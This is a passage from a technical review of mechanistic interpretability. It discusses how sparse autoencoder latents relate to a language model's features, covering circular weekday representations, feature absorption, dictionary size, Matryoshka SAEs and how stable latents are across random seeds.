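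The added assumption could fail even if every feature had a direction. A program that repeats a step keeps a count of the repetitions. A network might likewise have a direction for such a counter, but a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate that direction would have trouble working out what it was for.

Smith also doubts that a longer catalogue is always a better description. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six directions, one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. An SAE with enough latents might instead learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle", because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty for using both is 2λ, but a single latent for the combination would have a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The catalogue would be longer,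 but it would hide the fact that the model handles colour and shape separately.

Another objection, which Smith borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that some of a network's knowledge may not be explicitly represented. A chess program might follow the rule for moving knights because many small routines together produce legal moves, even though no direction represents the rule itself. A defender could reply that the hypothesis is about activations, while this knowledge is in the weights. That reply preserves the claim about activations, but the catalogue would no longer fully describe the model.

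The evidence clearly favours the weak version. Smith considered it well supported in 2024, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges that some concepts have approximately linear representations but that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for current language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions. For example, an older kind of network can represent the position of a word in concentric layers, like those of an onion. The survey also points out that the weak version is very hard to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear.

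### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found another kind of exception. They define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some set. A feature with several numbers might really be several features, so they also need to say when it is *reducible*. It is reducible if some rotation and shift separates its numbers into two groups, *a* and *b*, that are statistically independent:

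$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of parts that are never active together. Dog breeds might form such a mixture, while latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent.

To look for irreducible features, researchers grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In one cluster, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order. The months and the years of the 20th century also lay on circles, in order, in other clusters. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, however the axes are rotated. If a point is as far right as it can be, it must be halfway up. The days cluster ranked ninth of the 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

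They also tested whether models use these circles. They gave three models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2, which also has the circle, answered only 8. In the two better models, they replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did.

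The position on the circle therefore encodes the day that the model uses. It is less clear that the model does its arithmetic by moving around the circle, since later layers could instead read off which of seven positions the activation is in. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work in which Feucht and colleagues found circular representations of cyclic concepts in cases where the model did not compute with the circle.

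Gupta and her colleagues also examined the gaps between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

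Their other tests gave consistent results. When they moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Expressing uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring, and rarely into the gap between the days. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They acknowledged that part of the step pattern comes from the seven weekday words in the model's vocabulary, and that colours or other continuous concepts may behave differently.

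This affects how well the days meet the definition of an irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature is to a mixture by finding the narrow straight band that contains the most points. If all days are equally common, a band through any two of the seven tight clusters contains two-sevenths of the points, so the days look more like a mixture than a continuous ring would. The days still meet the definition to a degree, but less clearly than their circular shape suggests.

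### A model that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online forum raises a different difficulty. A model draws any animal a user names. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers draw the picture using only these numbers. An SAE trained on activations from the later layers might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each request involves only one animal and having a latent for each animal keeps the sparsity penalty low, even though no step of the drawing process would treat giraffes as a unit.

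The table shows what each definition counts as the feature in the two cases.

| Definition | Days of the week | Drawing model |
|---|---|---|
| Property that people understand | "Monday", or "day of the week" | "Giraffe" as well as "furriness" |
| Direction | One for each day, or two axes of the plane | One for each of the fifty numbers, and also one for "giraffe" |
| Property with its own neuron in a large enough network | Unknown | Unknown |
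| Smallest independent unit | The two-dimensional plane | The fifty numbers, or the animals |
| SAE latent | Many latents around the circle | "Giraffe" and "elephant" |

An SAE could cover the circle's plane with two latents only if both were usually active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE has many latents, each for a different part of the ring, and the circle corresponds to the whole cluster. In one test, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle in the plane given by such a cluster from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. In that layer, intervening on this circle worked slightly less well than intervening on a circle fitted directly to the activations. In layer 6, the SAE's circle still worked, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. The SAE had therefore found something real about the model, although no individual latent corresponded to it.

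The drawing model has a direction for "giraffe" because we can draw an arrow from the fifty numbers of an average animal to those of a giraffe. Activity along this direction would predict giraffes, and increasing it would make a drawing more like a giraffe, so the direction would pass the usual tests of prediction and causal effect.

A better test is to set the numbers to values that no training example had. Given the right fifty numbers, the later layers could draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none. A description in terms of the fifty numbers would help us predict this, but a list of known animals would not. That is a reason to prefer the fifty numbers as units, and it is the same reason that gold is a better category than "footwear under $100".

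The smallest independent unit depends on how we test for independence. Furriness and size may be correlated among real animals, and no request is for a giraffe and an elephant at once, so if we use statistics from the data, we could choose the animals as the units. If we instead change the numbers one at a time and watch the drawing, we will choose the fifty numbers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.

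Another participant in the forum replied that language models are less vulnerable to this problem. They perform many tasks but only a few at a time, so the variables for any one task are absent from most inputs. An SAE also has a limited dictionary, so it might not have room for a thousand animals alongside everything else and might learn the fifty numbers instead. This makes "giraffe" a less likely result, but the units reported for the same model could then depend on the size of the dictionary.

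### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the territory. A philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, applies this distinction to neural networks. The content is what a network represents, such as dog heads, and the vehicle is whatever part of the network represents it, such as a neuron or a direction. The post quotes an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues that uses "features" to mean both parts of a network connected by weights and dog-related properties that neurons recognise.

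*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues that it helps researchers ask clearer questions. For example, they can separate the question of whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, which is about content, from the question of whether it does so with one neuron or many, which is about vehicles.

A feature defined as a property that people understand is a content, and a feature defined as a direction is a vehicle. The "large enough network" definition identifies a content by the vehicle it would have in a network that may not exist. The direction of an SAE latent is a vehicle only if the language model uses it. A label for the latent, such as "giraffe", is an analyst's hypothesis about the content.

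Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. The giraffe direction would meet both conditions. Removing it would probably also spoil drawings of other long-necked animals, so we could exclude it only by adding a third condition, that other concepts keep their roles when the part is removed or changed. That condition might be too strict for real networks, where features interfere with one another through superposition.

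Someone who keeps the two senses apart still has to choose which vehicles are units, the giraffe direction or the fifty numbers. A comment under the philosopher's post describes this as the subtler difference, between features that researchers identify by local statistics and features they identify by their effect on the whole computation.

### Recent attempts at a formal definition

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) criticizes the definitions in interpretability for generally lacking a precise mathematical form. It contrasts them with deep learning theory, which defines feature learning by how training changes a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. That definition is exact, but it gives little information about what a network has learned.

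Barez and colleagues define a feature relative to a concept, as a geometric structure in activation space that passes their two tests, prediction and causal effect. "Geometric structure" is deliberately broad, so that a plane can qualify as well as a direction. Because a researcher has to choose the concept first, the definition suits research into how a model represents a particular concept, such as refusal. It cannot be used to count a model's features, and the giraffe direction qualifies as a feature under it.

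Lee and colleagues aim for claims that an experiment can refute. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within the model, the feature and the data. Their example is work by Neel Nanda and others on an existing network trained on records of the board game Othello. Using the network's activations, a linear method could tell whether a piece was black or white only 62–75% of the time, but it could tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent 99% of the time. Someone who had tested only for colour could have concluded that the same network did not represent the board linearly.

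*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that researchers must state which representations they treat as the same. If we rotate all the activations in a layer, perpendicular features stay perpendicular but may no longer line up with individual coordinates. If we stretch the space along one axis, perpendicular features may no longer be perpendicular. The days of the week would still lie in a plane, but their circle could become an ellipse. A researcher who treats stretched versions of a representation as equivalent can therefore claim that the days share a plane, but not that they form a circle.

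## What changes when the dictionary grows

Larger SAE dictionaries contain latents that smaller ones missed, but they also split some of the old latents, combine others, and leave some looking the same except for gaps in when they activate. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features, a larger dictionary would keep every latent of a smaller one and only add new ones.

### Splitting and absorption

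Computers often store data as base64, a code of letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and an SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded its examples and found readable text. Leask and colleagues cite this as a case of feature splitting, although it is a latent that splits.

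The third latent shows that a larger dictionary can reveal a distinction nobody had thought to look for. The Anthropic researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary would return the model's true features and that smaller dictionaries summarise them. If so, dictionary size would affect only the level of detail.

Absorption is harder to fit into this picture. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* illustrates it with a latent that seems to respond to words starting with L but doesn't activate on "lion". Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions of length one, and both have strength 1 when the word is "lion". If an SAE has one latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty on this word is 2λ. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself with a strength of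 √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "starts with L" latent can then be inactive on "lion" and respond to every other L-word as before.

An experiment in the same post matches this calculation. An SAE with four latents recovered four artificial features perfectly when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE used a single latent for the pair, with a strength of 1.42. In another version, where the second feature occurred without the first 5% of the time, absorption was slight at a low penalty and strong at a penalty four times as high. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share their weights prevented absorption in these small models, but the post reports no test of this on a language model.

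In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find the direction for a property, such as starting with S. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent closely matched this direction and responded to most S-words, but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" responded instead. Compared with the first latent, its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

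They then switched off the "short" latent and measured how much this changed the degree to which the model favored S when prompted for the word's first letter. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. After they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the "starts with S" latent did not capture. A latent that seemed to track deception could have similar gaps, and an analyst who relied on it would have no warning.

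Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. They also found harmless splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. Their metric probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents do not activate and one other latent clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a score that also covers partial absorption, where the main latent activates weakly.

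*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the usual description of absorption as a specific concept taking over part of a more general one. The absorbing latents often respond to a word and its translations, such as "home" and the German "zuhause". Such a latent overlaps with "starts with H" but isn't a special case of it, and on the words they share, the SAE uses the more specific one. The paper also points out that the absorption rate depends on a person's decision that each first letter should have a latent. That is true, but the experiment with "short" shows that the gap matters beyond the analyst's labels, because the model used the missing information.

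### Coloured shapes

The same pressure can also combine features that have no hierarchy. In Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, a single "blue square" latent with a strength of 1.41 reconstructs the activation just as accurately as separate "blue" and "square" latents with a strength of 1 each.

The table compares three possible dictionaries, assuming that all nine combinations are equally common.

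| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | Sum of strengths on a blue square | Average sum over all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | "blue" and "square" | 2 | 2 |
| The same six, plus "blue square" | 7 | "blue square" | 1.41 | 1.93 |
| All nine combinations | 9 | "blue square" | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations whenever the dictionary is large enough to include them. In the dictionary with seven latents, the "blue" latent responds to blue circles and blue triangles but not to blue squares, which is the same kind of gap as in absorption. A TopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents instead of applying a penalty, would still favour combinations, because each one uses one active latent instead of two and frees the other for something else.

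Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 combinations. An SAE with 50 latents could have one for each colour and each shape, but could cover only some of the combinations. The model would be the same whichever latents the SAE learned, so we can't tell from the latents alone whether the model handles colour and shape separately.

A small dictionary avoids some of these problems but has others. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that SAEs with too few latents mix up features that tend to occur together. A high penalty can also make an SAE too coarse. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when this happens for a family of concepts such as fruit. Suppose *k* fruits are present at once, each differing from the shared "fruit" direction by a separate component of size α. If each active latent costs λ, describing the fruits individually costs *k*λ. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error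 of *k*α². The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. So whether "apple" has its own latent can depend on a penalty the analyst sets.

### What a smaller dictionary misses

Leask and colleagues tested how much of the change between dictionary sizes is new information. Their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs all used layer 8 and the same sparsity penalty. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. They also used two public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

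Stitching moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction should improve. If the smaller SAE already has a similar latent, the reconstruction should get worse because it now counts the same feature twice. For instance, if the model represents "blue" with a strength of 1 and two latents each contribute 1, the reconstruction has a strength of 2 and a squared error of 1.

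Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar one in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, they called the larger SAE's latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 46 degrees) and a reconstruction latent otherwise. In Gemma, the cutoff was 0.4, or about 66 degrees.

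Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its overall error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half the difference.

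A reconstruction latent can't simply be added, so the researchers swapped it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. They linked latents across the two SAEs when their similarity was above the cutoff, and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect if the larger SAE describes much the same information more sparsely. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and from the smaller Gemma SAE to the larger.

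These results show that the smaller SAEs fail completeness, one of the three requirements for canonical units, because they lack information that the larger ones contain. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, though this does not prove that every possible dictionary is incomplete.

The exact number of novel latents is less certain because it depends on similarity cutoffs, which the researchers chose after looking at how similarity related to error. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma. The drop in error is better evidence because it measures what the added latents contribute.

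The same comparison is also evidence against a unique list of latents. SAEs of different sizes give different lists for the same layer, so no list can be definitive without a reason to prefer its size. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff, which suggests that the difference in size produces most of the novel latents. Reproducibility between seeds has to be tested separately.

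### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from a smaller dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four on average.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system used meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

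To check whether such decompositions generally made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents in a decomposition and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% from guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough to pick the right one.

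Meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. So some latents in larger SAEs are plausibly combinations of latents from smaller ones, as in the blue square example.

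This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but weaker evidence that the model represents Einstein only as the sum of those parts. The meta-SAE had to share directions between latents because its dictionary was about 21 times smaller than the set of latent directions it was rebuilding. It also accounted for only 55.47% of the variation in that set. Some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. The model might represent Einstein as a unit whose direction overlaps with those of related concepts. We would need to know what later layers do with the Einstein direction to decide between these possibilities.

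Meta-latents may not be atomic either, since another SAE might divide them again. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they recommend choosing a dictionary to suit the task. In one of their tests, a classifier judged each text using a single latent, and the best dictionary size varied across eight datasets.

### Nested dictionaries

Other researchers have tried to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. The best known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Its latents have a fixed order, and several groups of them, each starting from the first latent, must rebuild the activation on their own. In the main experiment, the SAE had to do so with its first 2,048 latents, with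 its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the errors at all these sizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here *M* is the list of sizes and *x̂*<sub>m</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. This version controls sparsity by keeping only the largest strengths in each batch of inputs.

The coloured shapes show why this helps. Suppose the first level has six latents and learns the three colours and three shapes, while the full dictionary also has room for all nine combinations. On a blue square, the SAE could switch off "blue" and "square" and use a "blue square" latent from the second level, but the first level would then reconstruct nothing and have a squared error of 2. If "blue" and "square" stay active, they reconstruct the activation exactly at both levels, so the combined latent is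 unnecessary.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a BatchTopK SAE, which controls sparsity in the same way but has only one level. Both averaged 40 active latents in Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

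Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had specific ones for names.

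Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. They had clearly outperformed their rivals on TPP and SCR, two tests of how cleanly an analyst can remove one concept by switching off latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at some settings both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, and concluded that researchers should stop using the two tests to evaluate SAEs. The audit did not cover the absorption score, so it does not affect the main result.

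Artificial data provides more direct support, because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. They did less well when very few latents were active, apparently because many latents never responded to anything. No design recovered the features perfectly. The test also suits nested dictionaries, since about two-thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies built into the data.

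Nesting can also cause problems. *SAE++* (2026) argues that if an early latent captures something irrelevant, the error carries into every later level, and proposes separate directions for each level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that latents within a level can still be redundant or combine several concepts. In one comparison in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs had a consistency score of 0.50, against 0.79 for matching pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time. But higher consistency does not guarantee better latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

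### Who chooses the levels

A Matryoshka SAE makes the choice of dictionary size less important, because an analyst can find both "punctuation mark" and "comma" in the same dictionary. But someone still has to choose the sizes of the levels. In the coloured-shapes example, a first level with nine latents instead of six would have room for all nine combinations, and nesting would no longer protect the separate colours and shapes.

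Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training. This avoids a fixed list, but the analyst must choose how likely each size is. Fixed sizes gave slightly better results. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that a few levels only partly fix the order of the latents, because latents within a level can still swap places.

Existing tests offer little help in choosing the number of levels. Chanin trained 12 Matryoshka SAEs, three for each of four designs that differed only in their number of levels. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs.

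An SAE could instead learn which latents belong together. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of latents in which the specific one is active only when the general one is. Two latents can meet this condition without any deeper link, so they add a second condition based on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. They report that their SAE finds such pairs much better than earlier designs and remains competitive on several standard tests. The analyst decides less of the arrangement this way, but has still chosen to look for parents and children. A latent for "home" and "zuhause" overlaps with "starts with H" without belonging under it, so a tree would have to leave out one of the connections.

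## What changes with the random seed

Training an SAE again from another seed can produce different latents, even with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The SAE's loss has many local optima, sets of weights that no small adjustment improves, and two runs that start from different random weights can end at different ones. The language model is the same in both runs, so any differences between the two dictionaries come from the training of the SAE.

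### Matching two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so the fifth latent of one SAE may correspond to the twenty-thousandth of another. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose the first SAE has latents A and B and the second has C and D. The cosine similarities are 0.9 for A and C, 0.8 for A and D, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.1 for B and D. Both A and B are closest to C, but pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm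 instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what makes a latent active. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The others, which they call orphans, mostly had partners that pointed in a quite different direction.

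Seven more seeds brought the total to nine runs. About 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 58% chance of lacking a counterpart in each comparison, independently of the other comparisons, only about 1% would have lacked one in all eight. So some latents are more likely to recur than others. The share found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

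In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. In experiments on Pythia, larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

Many orphans are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts activated the latent, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, and latents that recurred in more runs had better scores on average. Still, an analyst who had trained only the second SAE would have seen no sign that the first latent was missing.

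### How often a latent comes back

Nine runs give only a rough estimate of how likely a particular latent is to recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

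The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near this average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In their comparison of models, the figures for the same layer and dictionary size were 45% and 8%, so the exact shares are uncertain. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

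They then tested how much each group matters by switching latents off. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Losing the unstable latents still worsened the reconstruction much less, and it also did much less harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the model ran on the reconstruction. Unstable latents therefore matter less on average, but a latent that is active only on court citations could matter a great deal there and hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

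Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable latents tend to mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often mention phrases, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new ones.

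As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there, although automatic explanations could still score well. An analyst therefore can't infer from a good explanation that a latent will recur. The SAE's design alone also can't explain the stable latents of the trained GPT-2, because the same design produced few on the random network.

### Why the figures differ

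Paulo and Belrose's 30% and Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.75 both measure overlap between runs, since the reappearance rate, averaged over latents, is the share of one run's latents that have a match in another run. The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different models, different places in the network and dictionaries that differ eightfold in size.

The matching rules differ too. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same one and ignore the encoder. Both papers tried matching with and without the one-to-one requirement and found little difference. Also requiring the encoder directions to agree can only lower the share of latents that match.

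The share of unstable latents differs between models and can change greatly with dictionary size within one model, so no single percentage describes SAEs in general. In one layer of Pythia 160M, the share was 6% with 16,384 latents, 10% with 32,768 and 47% with 65,536. In the three layers of Gemma 2 2B that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, it was at most about 4% at all three sizes.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use a measure without a cutoff. They pair the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and average the pairs' cosines, ignoring signs. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, this average was about 0.80, which doesn't tell us what share of latents recur. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.8, and all of them would pass a cutoff of 0.7. It would also be 0.80 if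 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.5, but then only 60% would pass.

| Study | Model and location | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | Share with the same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
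| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share with any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched pairs | About 0.80 |

The 0.80 is also a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE. The rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

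Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlap more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the penalty-trained SAEs more stable. With about the same number of active latents, 0.3% of latents were unstable in their penalty-trained SAEs, compared with 10% in their TopK SAEs. However, the penalty-trained SAEs explained less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs). The higher stability is consistent with the 94% match that Leask and colleagues reported between penalty-trained SAEs of the same size.

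Song and colleagues found the opposite order. In their penalty-trained SAEs, many latents were rarely active and matched poorly, which lowered the average. Paulo and Belrose suggest that differences in how many latents never activate may explain part of the conflict.

### One plane, several dictionaries

Two runs can also differ because the data allow more than one good answer. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle's plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The SAE can reconstruct any point from at most two of them. For example, a point at 60 degrees is the sum of the latents at 0 and 120 degrees, each at strength 1.

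A second run places its three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. It rebuilds the same point from one latent instead of two, but does worse at 0 degrees, where the first run needs only one. The two dictionaries are equally good on average because the data are spread evenly around the circle. Yet each latent in one run is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other, a cosine of 0.5. The runs therefore share no latents by the 0.7 rule, although their latents span the same plane.

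With four latents at intervals of 90 degrees, the result is reversed. The worst possible rotation is 45 degrees, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so every latent counts as shared whatever the rotation. In general, *m* evenly spaced latents always match if

$$\cos\left(\frac{180^\circ}{m}\right) \geq 0.7$$

This holds for four or more latents, but with three the outcome depends on chance. The cutoff is an angle of 45.6 degrees, and under a random rotation the angle to the nearest latent is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 degrees. All three latents would therefore count as shared in 76% of comparisons, and none would in the other 24%. The SAE recovers the plane every time, so the count of shared latents doesn't reliably show whether the plane was recovered.

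Chance matches between directions become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. In a plane, a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given one about 25% of the time. The figure falls to 15% in three dimensions and to less than 1% in ten. Two runs could therefore find the same ten-dimensional subspace and still appear to have almost no features in common within it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this argument to curved shapes in general, which they call manifolds. An SAE can capture a manifold with a small group of latents that are active together and span the space around it, or it can tile the manifold, with each latent responding to a different patch. In either case there may be several equally valid solutions, and different seeds may lead to different ones. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains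 earlier reports of instability, and recommend looking for groups of latents by how they occur together.

How much an SAE's latents can vary between seeds depends on how evenly the data are spread. Gupta and colleagues found that the days of the week form separate clusters on a ring, so an SAE with seven latents available for that ring would probably place one on each cluster, whatever its seed. We expect more variation for a concept such as hue, if its values do lie evenly on a circle.

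### Subspaces that recur

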